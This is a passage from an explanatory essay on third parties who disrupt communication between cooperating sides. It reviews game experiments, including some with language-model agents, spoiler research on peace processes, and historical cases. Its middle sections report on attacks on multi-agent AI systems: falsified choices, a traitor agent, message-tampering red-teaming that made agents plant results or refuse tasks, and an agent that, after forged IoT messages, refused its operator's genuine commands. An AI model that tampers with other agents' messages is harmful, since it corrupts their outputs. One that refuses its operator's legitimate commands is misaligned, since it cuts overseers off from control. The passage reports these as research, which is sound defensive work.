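The experiment involved no interference, and its participants knew exactly how the information had travelled. They were unsure whether their partner understood the opportunity, whereas North may also wonder whether South has changed its mind. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this kind of cooperation, in which both partners gain, from altruism, in which one gives something up to help the other. The stand-down is the first kind, since neither side has to be generous.

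Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the effect of a mediator, a third party who tries to help the two sides. Two people negotiated how to share a resource. Each privately knew their own strength, which determined the payoffs if the talks ended in conflict. In theory, a mediator can make peace more likely even without resources, enforcement power or better information than the two parties. In the laboratory, people sent more sincere messages when there was a mediator, but they reached peace no more often.

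The peacemaker in Mexico City did much better, perhaps because the problem was easier. Most of his players wanted to match each other and lacked only confidence. People dividing a resource also have opposed interests, which no suggestion can remove. North and South are like the Mexico City players, unless they start quarreling over the valley itself again.

### Altered reports and altered actions

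Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also play these games when software turns their answers into moves. Experimenters can interfere with these agents in ways they could not with people. If they corrupt the channel, both agents are honest but the message that arrives is not the one sent, whereas a corrupted participant sends and does what the experimenters decide.

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, corrupted both at once. Seven language models played a repeated stag hunt in groups of two, three or five copies of the same model. The payoffs were those of the stand-down game, with hunting the stag in place of standing down, and the hunt succeeded if enough agents joined. The agents spoke in a fixed order, and each saw the choices and reasons that earlier speakers had reported.

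In each run, software reversed the choices of a fixed set of agents. If one of these agents chose stag, the record showed hare with a newly written reason, and the game counted the choice as hare. Choices of hare became stag in the same way. The instructions invited agents to consider whether they trusted the others, but nobody told them how many agents' choices the software had reversed, or whose.

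Liu and colleagues calculated success both from the agents' original choices and from the actions the game carried out. With five agents and at least three needed to catch the stag, the two measures gave different results.

| Altered agents | Success by original choices | Success as carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the fall from 97% to 12% follows from arithmetic. Suppose all five agents choose the stag. If the software alters one or two of their choices, at least three stag choices remain and the hunt succeeds. If it alters three, only two remain and the hunt fails. If it alters four, the hunt can succeed only if at least two of those four agents chose the hare and had their choice changed to the stag, so a more cooperative group does worse.

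The fall from 97% to 78% reflects the agents' own decisions, but its size is uncertain because Liu and colleagues ran no five-agent games without alteration for comparison. The original choices also differ from what the agents would have chosen in an honest group, because later speakers had already seen altered reports.

The agents responded to those reports. An honest agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag when the record contained only stags than when it contained none. A simple rule that an agent hunts the stag when a large enough share of the reports are of stag matched 83% of honest agents' choices. A rule that gave less weight to speakers whose earlier reports had not fitted the outcome matched 85%, a difference too small to show that the agents kept track of who was reliable. The match was only 62% for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

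The agents were right to believe the reports, because altering a report also altered the move that counted. An agent that saw three hares knew that the hunt would fail. In the valley, this would be like the group in the hills changing South's yes to a no on the radio and also keeping South's soldiers in their trenches. North would be right to stay armed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how agents cope with misleading messages. Liu and colleagues say that this needs a test in which software alters the report but not the action, which they leave for later work.

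Honest agents still earned much less than they would have if the game had carried out the original choices. With three of the five agents altered, honest agents earned 1.70 on average instead of 3.22. With four altered, they earned 1.44. Both amounts are below the 2 they could have earned by hunting hare every time.

In a smaller comparison with three of the models, the software replaced the altered agents' choices with random ones, which is a little closer to accidental noise than reversing them. In the first round, groups succeeded 82% of the time with random choices and 61% with reversed ones, but by the third round both figures were 71%. The early difference doesn't necessarily mean that the agents recognised anything, since a random replacement leaves the choice unchanged half the time.

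### Agents that promise one thing and do another

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) left the channel intact and corrupted a participant. In computer science, a "Byzantine" member of a group is one that may lie or misbehave in any way. Four agents, each running on a different language model, played five rounds of a stag hunt. Each got 10 if all four hunted the stag. Otherwise, stag hunters got 0 and hare hunters got 3. An agent should hunt the stag if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that all three others will. If the three decide independently and are equally likely to hunt the stag, each must be at least 67% likely to do so.

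Each agent broadcast a single word before every round. El Mir and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment such a broadcast raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In their own games without a traitor, all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds.

They then replaced one agent with a program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. Catching the stag required all four players, so the success rate was 0% whatever the loyal agents did. In the first round, 98% of the loyal agents hunted the stag. This fell to 43% in the second round, after they had seen the betrayal, and to 38% in the last round.

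The average combines two kinds of response. El Mir and colleagues call a model defection-prone if, in more than half of its games, it hunted hare in every round after the first betrayal, and cooperation-persistent otherwise. In the main line-up, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted only hare after the first betrayal in all of their games. Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13, and otherwise they kept returning to the stag. In one game, after losing four rounds in a row, Qwen still reasoned that the repeated friendly words might be a sign of growing trust. The defection-prone models earned 2.42 per round and the persistent ones 0.45.

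Giving up was the right response to this traitor, who never stopped, but it would be the wrong response to a disruptor who staged a single breach between two willing sides. A defection-prone North would stay armed for good and lose a deal that was still available, while a persistent North would lose one round and recover. Because the experiment had a real traitor, the models could only benefit from suspicion. When the program betrayed the group only half the time, all four still succeeded in 12% of rounds, and the ratio of earnings between the two kinds of model fell from 5.4 to 2.6.

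The types are not fixed traits either. GPT-4o gave up after a betrayal in every four-player game, but in fewer than half of the games with five or six players. It also sometimes hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. In one such game, all the players had broadcast "stag" in some form, and GPT-4o reasoned that differences in capitalization could be a sign of uncertainty. Five of the six models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

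### Hidden and disclosed limits on who hears whom

El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a traitor in which agents did not receive all the messages. In a ring, each agent saw its two neighbours' messages but not the fourth agent's. In a star, the agent in the middle saw every message and the others saw only the middle agent's. Only some agents were told in their instructions that they could not see every message. The researchers measured the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag.

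| | Everyone sees every word | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions describe the limits | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Instructions do not mention them | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In the ring without disclosure, each agent missed one of three messages, but the groups still cooperated in every round. El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation fails because agents reason about what they might not be seeing, and that the lost message itself does no harm. They add that a system may weaken its agents' cooperation by describing the network to them.

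However, the two sets of instructions differed in more than whether they disclosed the limits. The version that disclosed them also told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and asked whether it was safe to cooperate. The other version left out the number of players and removed hidden players' past moves from the history.

Such wording can matter a lot. In the first column, where nobody missed any messages, the two versions gave 70% and 100%. The ordinary game, whose instructions gave the number of players and did not mention visibility, gave 77%. Leaving out the number of players may account for much of the difference in that column. An agent in the undisclosed ring saw two other players' words and no player count, so it could reasonably have believed that it was playing with only those two and had no missing message to worry about.

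That makes the result hard to apply to North, which knows that South exists and is supposed to reply. North would notice if a disruptor blocked the reply. The undisclosed games are closer to a case in which neither North nor South knows that a third force shares the valley.

The models split into the same two groups in the disclosed ring. Llama and Qwen, which had kept cooperating after a betrayal, hunted the stag 67% and 59% of the time, compared with 7% for Mixtral and 8% for DeepSeek. The difference disappeared in the undisclosed games. The same models therefore tended to play safe in response to both a betrayal and a hidden message.

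El Mir and colleagues also argue that a traitor and a star network worsen each other's effects. Loyal agents in a star hunted the stag 13% of the time when the traitor was in the middle and 28% when it was on the edge, against 50% when everyone could see every message. But the rate was 24% in the disclosed star with no traitor, so only a traitor in the middle clearly lowered it.

### Altered messages between sound agents

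The closest case to a disruptor who cannot reach either side's camp is an outsider who corrupts the messages between honest participants. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of three or more agents, most of them built on GPT-4o, that worked together on science questions and programming tasks. The outsider could read and change the messages that one agent received but could not alter the agents themselves.

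In some runs the outsider tried to plant a particular result in the group's answer, and in others it tried to make the group refuse the task. It succeeded more than 40% of the time in every main setting and more than 70% of the time in most of them.

The arrangement of the agents mattered most when the outsider was trying to plant a result. On biology questions in one framework, the outsider succeeded 93% of the time when agents passed their work along a chain, but 44% of the time when all three could talk to one another. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the other agents, who could notice a suspicious change and challenge it. Open discussion gave hardly any protection when the outsider wanted the agents to refuse the task, which is usually a disruptor's goal. The outsider succeeded at this 96% of the time in the chain and 95% in the open group.

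He and colleagues also tested two existing systems in which a team of agents writes software. In one, which passes work along a chain with no step for checking it, the outsider succeeded in at least 75% of runs. In the other, it never succeeded when it altered messages to two of the four agents they tested, and it succeeded in 45% to 69% of runs with the other two. The second system specifies the goal and output of each stage, so a message with different instructions can do less damage. Groups built on stronger models resisted better, but the outsider was also more effective when it used a stronger model.

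Unlike the two sides in a stand-down, these agents worked for the same user and had nothing to fear from each other, so the experiment measured how easily a false message gets through, not how much trust remains afterwards. If agents can check who wrote a message and whether anyone has changed it, they can discard altered messages. But the outsider can still cause messages to be lost, and the agents still have to decide how to respond when that happens.

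Agents tend to believe messages they cannot check. *AgentsNet* (2025) tested groups of language models that solve problems by exchanging messages with their neighbours in a network. The agents generally accepted what a neighbour told them and sometimes failed to question errors, including false claims about the shape of the network. They could also help each other, for example by pointing out conflicts between two other agents' answers. Other groups failed without any false information, because they agreed on a strategy too late or each agent followed its own plan without telling the others.

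### When suspicion does the disruptor's work

An agent can also go from trusting every message to rejecting genuine ones. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) describes a test network in which AI agents coordinated over MQTT, a common messaging system for connected devices. The researchers sent a series of forged messages to test whether the agents checked where a message came from. Afterwards, the agent in charge of the others began to treat all MQTT traffic as potentially hostile and refused genuine commands from its operator. The operator had to resolve the problem through Telegram, a separate service that the agent still trusted.

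The participants were working properly and the genuine commands arrived intact, but the agent stopped distinguishing those commands from the forgeries. The attacker had not taken control of anything, so someone who can only publish false messages could cut an operator off from its own agents.

Nobody had warned this agent, which drew its own conclusion from the evidence. El Mir and colleagues' disclosed games seem to test whether a warning does similar harm. Accurate information about a risk cannot worsen the expected result for a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but it can when there are two, because each also reacts to the other's doubt. Both may then stay armed on a night when nobody interferes.

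But some of that lost cooperation is justified, because a South that hasn't heard of the disruptor stands down alone, night after night. El Mir and colleagues' disclosed games had no traitor, so caution could only lose the agents points, while in their games with a traitor it could only save them points. To find out whether a warning does more harm than good, researchers would have to vary the warning and the interference separately and keep the rest of the instructions the same.

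The content of the warning probably matters too. In the disclosed ring, the instructions told each agent that it could not see some messages but gave it no way to check on the player it couldn't hear. The agent on the MQTT network recovered when its operator reached it through another channel. A warning that a channel is unreliable may do less damage if it comes with a second channel, although none of these experiments compares warnings with and without one.

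### Lost messages and a missing test

Fewer experiments deal with messages that fail without an attacker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a test that injected faults into the messages between agents in 29,000 runs. Agents working in a sequence or a hierarchy completed about 3% of their tasks, while agents in a flat group, where information could travel by more than one path, completed 53%. The chain was also fragile in He and colleagues' experiment, which involved an attacker.

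In the same test, 21% of the failures gave no immediate signal. With no missing confirmation to alert them, agents in these cases carry on as if nothing were wrong, as South does after sending its last message.

Messages can also arrive and go unread. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) studies agents that receive more messages than they can read or remember, and compares rules for choosing between them, such as reading the newest first, reading messages with stakes attached first, or forgetting the oldest. The losses aren't malicious, but they depend on the rule. If North's agent reads the newest messages first, a disruptor could keep it from reading South's confirmation by sending many later messages, and the agent's records would show only heavy traffic that night.

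Sometimes one side loses track of what it has said or done on another channel. On the MQTT network, an agent took part in an experiment through one channel, but its Telegram session had no record of the experiment. If South confirmed something by radio but denied it by courier, it would look dishonest to North, even though no message had been lost and nobody had interfered.

None of these experiments puts two agents in the generals' position, with one unreliable line between them and a penalty for acting alone, or has an agent judge whether a message was lost deliberately or by accident. How well language models would do at either task seems to be an open question.

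A fair test could be based on the valley scenario. Two honest agents, each told that the other is honest, play the announcement-and-confirmation game night after night. In some games the software loses one message in ten at random, and in others it also destroys every confirmation. In both kinds of game, South's agent stands down on the first night if the announcement arrives, and learns whether its confirmation got through only in the morning, from what North has done.

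Suppose South initially thinks there is a 1% chance of a disruptor. One confirmation in ten is lost by accident, and a loss is ten times as likely if a disruptor is present. After one loss, the chance of a disruptor rises to about 9%, and South should stand down again. After two losses in a row it is about 50%, above the earlier limit of 4/9 for this arrangement, so South should refuse on the third night. An agent that refuses after the first loss gives up deals because of ordinary accidents, while one that still stands down on the fifth night would probably keep doing so for as long as the disruptor continued.

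## What research on peace processes shows about spoilers

The players in those experiments risked points or a few dollars. Researchers who study peace processes look at agreements whose collapse led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. They cannot run the same talks twice, once with an attack and once without, so they have to compare different wars or different moments in the same war.

The American political scientist Stephen Stedman shaped this research with *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, published in 1997. He had been an observer in Angola in 1992, when the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the result of an election and went back to war, and about 300,000 people died. According to E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories*, Stedman thought earlier writers had wrongly assumed that everyone who joins peace talks wants peace and lacks only trust.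 In the valley, that would mean assuming that North and South both have the payoffs of the stand-down game.

### Types of spoiler and ways to handle them

Under Stedman's definition, a group can be a spoiler only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed to a pact or signed an agreement, because before that there is no peace to undermine. He classifies spoilers by their goals.

- A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as redress of a grievance, a share of power or safety for its followers. It may still refuse to give up that demand at any price.
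- A total spoiler wants all the power, and its goals do not change. If it signs an agreement, it does so as a tactic.
- A greedy spoiler wants more when the costs and risks are low and settles for less when they are high.

Inside spoilers, who have signed the agreement, tend to work by stealth. They comply enough to look sincere but not enough to weaken their armies. Outside spoilers tend to use open violence. They often assassinate moderates, time massacres to coincide with progress in the talks, and find allies in the army and police who will sabotage a deal. Sometimes only the leader or only the followers stand in the way of a settlement. Zimbabwe's warring parties could settle only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith at the head of the government.

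Stedman calls the outside states and organisations that oversee a peace agreement its custodians. They can give a spoiler what it asks for (inducement), hold it to agreed standards through rewards, penalties and persuasion (socialisation), or punish or weaken it (coercion). Coercion includes threats and military force, but custodians more often use two milder forms. They announce that the peace will go ahead on a fixed schedule, usually towards an election, whether or not the spoiler joins (the "departing train"), or they threaten to withdraw their own peacekeepers.

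Stedman compared five cases and concluded that a concession can satisfy a limited spoiler if the other parties can live with it. The same concession encourages a greedy spoiler to ask for more and strengthens a total one. Threats also work badly against a total spoiler because it will call a bluff, and outside parties who threaten to withdraw are offering it what it wants. The remaining options against a total spoiler are to use force or to make clear that the peace process will go ahead with or without it, which Stedman calls the "departing train" strategy.

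| Spoiler | Type | Custodians' main strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDR, Rwanda | Total | Threat to withdraw | Failure |
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | Total | Departing train | Success |
| UNITA, Savimbi's movement in Angola | Greedy | Inducement | Failure |
| State of Cambodia, the sitting government | Greedy | Inducement | Failure |
| RENAMO, Mozambique | Limited | Inducement and socialisation | Success |

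In Rwanda the United Nations (UN) faced two spoilers and chose a strategy that suited only one of them. President Juvénal Habyarimana signed the Arusha Accords in August 1993 with a rebel force made up mostly of Tutsi exiles, and then stalled. The CDR, a Hutu extremist movement left out of the accords, opposed any compromise. Some analysts thought Habyarimana was an extremist playing for time, while others thought he feared his own side would kill him if he went ahead. US officials assumed that he could deliver his followers, and the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless he carried out the accords.

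The threat put pressure on Habyarimana, but it also emboldened the CDR. In January 1994 a defector had told the UN commander, Roméo Dallaire, that extremists planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers to drive the mission out of the country. Dallaire asked for permission to search for hidden weapons, but his headquarters allowed him to search only together with local authorities, some of whom the defector had implicated. The genocide later that year killed more than 800,000 people in less than three months.

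Stedman concludes that the custodians make the crucial difference between a spoiler's success and failure, but his cases support a narrower claim. The UN was the main custodian in all five cases, and he deliberately leaves out what the local parties did to protect the peace, so he cannot compare the two influences. He also counts a case as a success if the spoiler ended up weaker relative to its opponents, so the Khmer Rouge case qualifies even though they were still fighting when he did his research. The best comparison in the table is between the two total spoilers, in Cambodia and Rwanda, who faced different strategies with different results, but the two countries also differed in many other ways. Stedman calls his findings provisional and points out that the cases influenced one another, because some UN staff worked on several and the spoilers probably learned from each other.

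### Who gets called a spoiler

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major argued in the journal *International Security* that the balance of power between the factions affects whether an accord succeeds more than the type of spoiler does. A leader with Savimbi's goals but a much smaller army might have accepted defeat at the polls.

The greedy type is especially open to this criticism, since its goals are supposed to grow and shrink with its opportunities. An analyst can say that such a party kept the peace because it would have lost too much by fighting, or went back to war because it expected to lose little, so no behaviour would count against the label. RENAMO, which had a reputation as the "Khmer Rouge of Africa", stalled, and threatened to boycott the election and return to war, before it took its seats in parliament and disarmed. Stedman classes it as a limited spoiler, but if it had carried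 out its threats, observers could have cited its earlier delays and threats as proof that it was a total one.

Stedman says he judged each spoiler's type from evidence of its intentions at the time, which in principle answers the charge of circularity. But the answer is less reassuring because he wrote after the outcomes were known, and people dealing with a spoiler have to judge its type beforehand. In Rwanda, they had plenty of evidence about Habyarimana and still could not agree on his type.

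Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Peace Building and Spoilers*, object that the word "spoiler" divides people into those for and those against a settlement, when a group may have sound reasons to reject particular terms. Its reasonable demands can look like sabotage to the other side. Mediators can make spoiling worse by bringing money and recognition that groups compete for, or by making concessions to a violent group to keep their own efforts from failing. Their edited book, *Challenges to Peacebuilding* (2006), applies the term to governments and diasporas as well as rebels, and includes the argument that a badly designed or imposed peace can produce spoilers.

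Some definitions of "spoiler" build in a preference for the deal. Miriam Fendius Elman's *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace* (2015) applies the word to groups that try to foil an agreement that the government and most of the public prefer, including by nonviolent means such as the courts and the media. Under that definition, a citizen who sues to stop a treaty could be a spoiler. Stedman's definition excludes her because it requires violence, which is a good reason to keep that requirement.

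The objection also has limits. Newman and Richmond accept that some groups profit from war and that no compromise will win them over. In Rwanda, the United States and France wanted to include the CDR in the new government, but the rebels vetoed it. The CDR's followers were soon publicly advocating extermination, so it is hard to see what share of power would have satisfied them. E-International Relations argues that custodians can combine the two approaches, using a group's aims to judge which offer might satisfy it, and its strength and circumstances to judge how much damage it can do if none does.

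### How often spoiling happens, and what it does

Most peace agreements are not followed by spoiling. Andrew Reiter makes this point in *Fighting Over Peace* (2016) in response to earlier research, which mostly examined cases where spoiling had occurred and so could not show why it was absent elsewhere. Using data on civil war agreements from 1990 to 2011, the book's chapter *Where Spoiling Occurs* finds spoiling after 65 of 301 agreements (22%) and in 46 of 138 peace processes (33%). The share of processes is higher because one process often includes several agreements.

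Reiter distinguishes termination spoiling, which is violence meant to end an agreement, from modification spoiling, which is violence meant to change its terms or how the parties carry it out. His chapter *Who Spoils and Why* finds that the two are equally common. This gives numerical support to Newman and Richmond's objection, since about half of the violence that looks like an attack on peace is a way of bargaining over it.

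| | Termination spoiling | Modification spoiling |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is more likely | Among groups outside the agreement, after comprehensive agreements, and in wars without resources that are easy to loot | After comprehensive agreements, in wars over control of the central government, and in more open political systems |
| Usual effect | Little, because most such groups are too weak | Changes to the deal if the group is strong |

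Right-wing paramilitaries in Guatemala and El Salvador tried to wreck peace agreements in the early 1990s, but the parties largely ignored them. Reiter finds termination spoiling dangerous in two situations: when outsiders act for a government that doesn't want to comply, and when the agreement has left out a powerful group. In the valley, the first situation would be like South paying the group in the hills.

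He also argues that spoiling can strengthen peace in the long run by exposing flaws in an agreement and pushing the parties to recommit to it. His example is Nepal, where the government signed a peace agreement with Maoist rebels in November 2006. Months later the rebels withdrew and threatened to go back to war, because the monarchy that the agreement had abolished was still in place and because they wanted more parliamentary seats filled by proportional representation. The government revised the electoral system, the rebels rejoined and became the largest party in government, and the king lost his throne.

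The Nepalese case is consistent with Reiter's claim but doesn't establish it. Rebels who come back for a better electoral system probably already wanted peace, and it might have lasted without their threat. Reiter's figures measure how often groups attack agreements, not how often the attacks succeed. His conclusions about effects come from a close reading of cases. He also acknowledges that some demands for changes are impossible to meet and are signs that the peace is about to fail.

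In the Philippines, armed groups damaged a peace agreement by making others doubt that it would work. The government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front signed the agreement in 2014 after 17 years of talks, and breakaway factions and other armed groups attacked it at once. In May 2015 a senator cited those groups in opposing the law that would have carried out the agreement, arguing that passing the law would not bring peace. The groups had made the Front seem unable to keep its promise, but they had not shown that it was insincere, and the senator didn't claim that they had. Even a sincere partner cannot remove doubts about its capability by giving assurances.

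Peace agreements also hold more often than their reputation suggests. Quinn and Sharif (2022), in *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories*, found that three out of four comprehensive agreements kept the peace among those who signed them. When signatories returned to war over control of the central government, they most often did so in the first year. The measure covers only signatories, so an outside group could keep bombing for a decade without the agreement counting as a failure. It is still the right measure for two sides who want to know whether they can trust each other.

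### What terrorism does to talks

Michael Findley and Joseph Young studied civil wars in many countries, including Angola, Bangladesh, Colombia and Iraq, in a paper in *The Journal of Politics*. According to American University's *Spoiling for a Fight*, they found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail peace processes, and that attacks after a lull in the fighting are often followed by a return to civil war.

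Young advises negotiators to expect such violence and try to carry on. Even an awful attack, he says, may not be a sign that the other side isn't interested in a deal. This agrees with Kydd and Walter's model, in which an attack lowers trust only if it is more likely when the partner is acting in bad faith. If North is sure that the group in the hills will attack whatever South does, an attack leaves North's trust unchanged at 0.7. The advice fails if the partner could have stopped the attack and chose not to.

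Findley and Young did not try to assign motives to the attackers, so their result mixes attacks meant to wreck talks with attacks that had other aims. Young suggests that some Colombian groups might be using violence to demand a place in the negotiations. Violence may also rise because the peace is already failing, so an attack that comes before a war did not necessarily cause it.

Other researchers disagree about whether terrorism helps the groups that use it achieve their goals. *Do Terrorists Win?* (2016) compares the outcomes of civil wars and concludes that terrorism helps rebel groups survive, but not win or gain concessions. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas 2014) followed African conflicts over shorter periods and found that more attacks were associated with more rebel participation in talks and, later, more concessions. Both results can be true, because a group might use terrorism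 to get into negotiations and still gain no more in the end than rebels who never used it.

A disruptor has an easier task than either kind of rebel, because it only needs the talks between two other parties to fail. Evidence that terrorists rarely achieve their political goals therefore should not reassure North and South much. Thomas's result also raises a problem for trying to win over spoilers with concessions, since other groups may learn to attack if they see concessions follow attacks.

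### Six attacks during negotiations

Kristine Höglund's *Negotiations Amidst Violence* (2004) examines why some violence derails peace talks and some does not. She compared two incidents from each of three peace processes, using news reports, official statements, and interviews with negotiators and academics. She counted it as a crisis when a side moved away from a settlement, for example by cancelling talks or taking back concessions.

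| Incident | What followed | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, June 1992: massacre of supporters of the African National Congress (ANC) in Boipatong | The ANC broke off negotiations | Stopped for months |
| South Africa, April 1993: a right-wing extremist murdered the ANC leader Chris Hani | Nelson Mandela appealed for calm on live television | Continued |
| Sri Lanka, October 1994: a suicide bomber killed the presidential candidate Gamini Dissanayake and some 50 others | The Tamil Tigers, the rebels in the talks, neither condemned the attack nor claimed it | Paused, then resumed |
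| Sri Lanka, April 1995: the Tamil Tigers attacked Trincomalee harbour | The government took back concessions | Ended |
| Guatemala, October 1995: soldiers killed 11 people in the village of Xamán | The president accepted responsibility | Continued |
| Guatemala, August 1996: guerrillas kidnapped Olga de Novella, an elderly businesswoman | The guerrillas' chief negotiator resigned | Paused, then resumed |

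The number of victims explains little about whether violence stops a peace process. The kidnapping of one woman stopped the Guatemalan talks, while a massacre ten months earlier had not. South Africa held its first democratic election after nearly 15,000 political killings in about four years.

Höglund looks instead at how each incident affected trust. Negotiators have to believe that the other side is both willing to make peace and able to enforce it. Kydd and Walter's model makes the same distinction. The kidnapping cast doubt on both, because one of the guerrillas' own constituent groups had carried it out while their leaders were negotiating. Trust within each side matters too. After Dissanayake's murder, the main opposition party campaigned fiercely against Prime Minister Chandrika Kumaratunga's peace initiative, and she could not continue the talks. She resumed them after winning the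 presidential election, which gave her a fresh mandate. In the stand-down game each side is a single player, so a disruptor can only affect what North thinks of South. In Sri Lanka the bomb also changed what domestic politics allowed one side's leader to do.

The response to an attack could limit the harm to a peace process. After the Xamán massacre, Guatemala's defence minister blamed the villagers. President Ramiro de León Carpio rejected that account, travelled to the village, set up a commission of inquiry and accepted the minister's resignation. A UN human rights mission reached the site quickly and gathered enough evidence to establish that the army was responsible. Höglund thinks the massacre may even have strengthened the peace process. By contrast, after Dissanayake's murder, the Tigers' silence made it hard for Kumaratunga to persuade her followers that the Tigers were a trustworthy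 partner.

Talks that had recently made progress held up better. South Africa's negotiations were in trouble before Boipatong, and the ANC had begun mass protests to pressure the government. By the time of Hani's murder, the two sides had an end in sight. Höglund also found that talks seemed to recover more easily when the parties only stopped meeting than when they went back on what they had agreed. The Guatemalan government suspended talks after the kidnapping but kept its earlier concessions, and the guerrillas returned with changes to the timetable that brought a permanent ceasefire sooner than planned. After Trincomalee, the Sri Lankan government reimposed part of its embargo on areas the Tigers held, and the two sides had no contact. North could likewise postpone a stand-down for a week without reoccupying the trenches it has already left.

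Six cases are too few to separate the effects of willingness, unity at home, recent progress, a mediator and a good response, which varied together. The UN was present for both Guatemalan incidents, and only one of them caused a crisis. The South African talks survived Hani's murder with far less outside involvement. So in this small sample, having a third party present was neither sufficient nor necessary to avoid a crisis. Momentum is also hard to judge without knowing how the talks turned out. Höglund also mentions a simpler explanation for the Xamán case, that an approaching election had already slowed the talks, so there was less to disrupt.

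She counted only violence by a party to the talks, one of its factions or a group associated with it. Such attacks give the victim the most reason to suspect its negotiating partner, yet the talks survived five of the six. Talks should more easily survive an attack by someone with no ties to either side, provided that both sides can establish who did it. The killing of Hani comes closest to that case. His killer was an extremist, not one of the government's negotiators, and the talks continued.

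### Where the evidence runs out

Attackers choose when to strike, as Hamas did and as Stedman's outside spoilers tend to do. Comparing peace processes that were attacked with those that weren't is therefore misleading, and can either overstate or understate the effect of the attacks.

Suppose there are 100 peace processes. Without attacks, the 50 strong ones would hold 90% of the time and the 50 fragile ones would hold 40% of the time. In the first row below, attacks do no harm, but disruptors mostly pick fragile processes, perhaps because a failing state cannot stop them. In the second, every attack cuts the chance of peace by 20 percentage points, and disruptors mostly pick strong processes because those threaten them most.

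| | Attacked processes that hold | Unattacked processes that hold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless attacks, on 40 fragile and 10 strong processes | 50% | 80% |
| Harmful attacks, on 10 fragile and 40 strong processes | 60% | 50% |

A researcher who saw only the first row would conclude that attacks destroy peace, while the second row alone might suggest that they help it. Reiter may have made the second error in claiming that spoiling can strengthen an agreement. To avoid both errors, researchers need to measure how strong each process was just before the attack, without looking at what happened next. Höglund's cases come closer to this than the counts do because she compares two moments in the same negotiation, but she too had to judge its momentum afterwards.

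The records also leave out attempts that failed or stayed secret. Dallaire learned of the plan against the Belgian peacekeepers only because somebody defected. If the police arrest a bomber on the way to a summit, a list of attacks may not include the attempt. Inside spoilers prefer to hide what they do, so such lists probably understate their share. An attack successfully blamed on the other side distorts the data more than a missing one, because it is recorded under the wrong name.

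Most importantly, most of these researchers count violence. A disruptor who jams a radio, alters a letter or sends a false order may cause a war without appearing in any of the figures above, unless someone gets hurt at the time. The 22% figure for agreements that faced spoiling therefore does not measure how often someone tampered with messages between the two sides. The evidence on tampering consists of individual cases in which an outsider got caught or one side later opened its archives.

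## Cases in which the channel or its messengers were attacked

The known cases range from a well-documented attempt to seize a recording to recent episodes in which nobody has shown that a disruptor existed.

### The search for the emperor's recording, 1945

By the evening of 14 August 1945, Japan's government had decided to surrender. It sent its acceptance of the Allied terms through neutral Switzerland, and Emperor Hirohito recorded an announcement for the national broadcaster, NHK, to play at noon the next day. Millions of Japanese soldiers were still under arms at home and across Asia, and an order from the emperor was the message most likely to make them all stop fighting.

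That night, a group of army officers led by Major Kenji Hatanaka tried to keep the recording off the air. They asked Lieutenant General Takeshi Mori, who commanded the division guarding the palace, to join them. When he refused, they killed him and used his seal to issue an order in his name. The guards believed the order and sealed off the palace, cut telephone lines, detained the recording crew and spent hours searching for the discs. A court chamberlain, Yoshihiro Tokugawa, had locked the discs in a small safe in an office used by the empress's attendants, and the soldiers never found them.

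Around dawn, General Shizuichi Tanaka, who commanded the army district that included Tokyo, came to the palace and told the guards' officers that the order was false. Hatanaka had meanwhile gone to NHK and demanded to speak on air, but the staff refused. Palace officials sent the two sets of discs out by separate routes, and NHK broadcast the announcement at noon, shortly after Hatanaka shot himself.

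This case only partly parallels that of North and South. Hatanaka's group belonged to one of the two sides, and it attacked the link between Japan's leader and his own forces. The two sides had already finished their exchange, and President Truman announced the surrender at 8 a.m. Tokyo time, four hours before the broadcast. One side was surrendering to the other, so this was not a stand-down game.

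But an agreement between leaders has little effect until their soldiers hear of it. If the discs had disappeared, Allied troops might have met Japanese units still fighting after Tokyo had accepted the terms, and would have had trouble telling whether the order to stop had been blocked or Japan had broken its promise. In the days after the broadcast, the emperor also sent princes of his family to the overseas commands to deliver the order in person.

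That night is well documented. Tokugawa, members of the recording crew and several of the conspirators survived and described it, and the Pacific War Research Society, a group of Japanese writers, collected such accounts in *Japan's Longest Day* (1965). The discs also survived, and the Imperial Household Agency released a restored version of the recording in 2015.

### A private route to Saigon, 1968

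In October 1968, American and North Vietnamese negotiators in Paris had the outline of a deal. The United States would stop bombing North Vietnam, and the talks would widen to include South Vietnam's government and the communist National Liberation Front. President Lyndon Johnson therefore needed his ally, South Vietnamese President Nguyen Van Thieu, to send a delegation.

A breakthrough just before the election on 5 November would have helped Johnson's vice president, Hubert Humphrey, against Richard Nixon. Anna Chennault, a Republican fundraiser, knew South Vietnam's ambassador in Washington, Bui Diem. Both of their memoirs describe a meeting with Nixon in New York that July. In the last weeks of the campaign, she urged the South Vietnamese to hold out, arguing that they could expect better treatment from Nixon.

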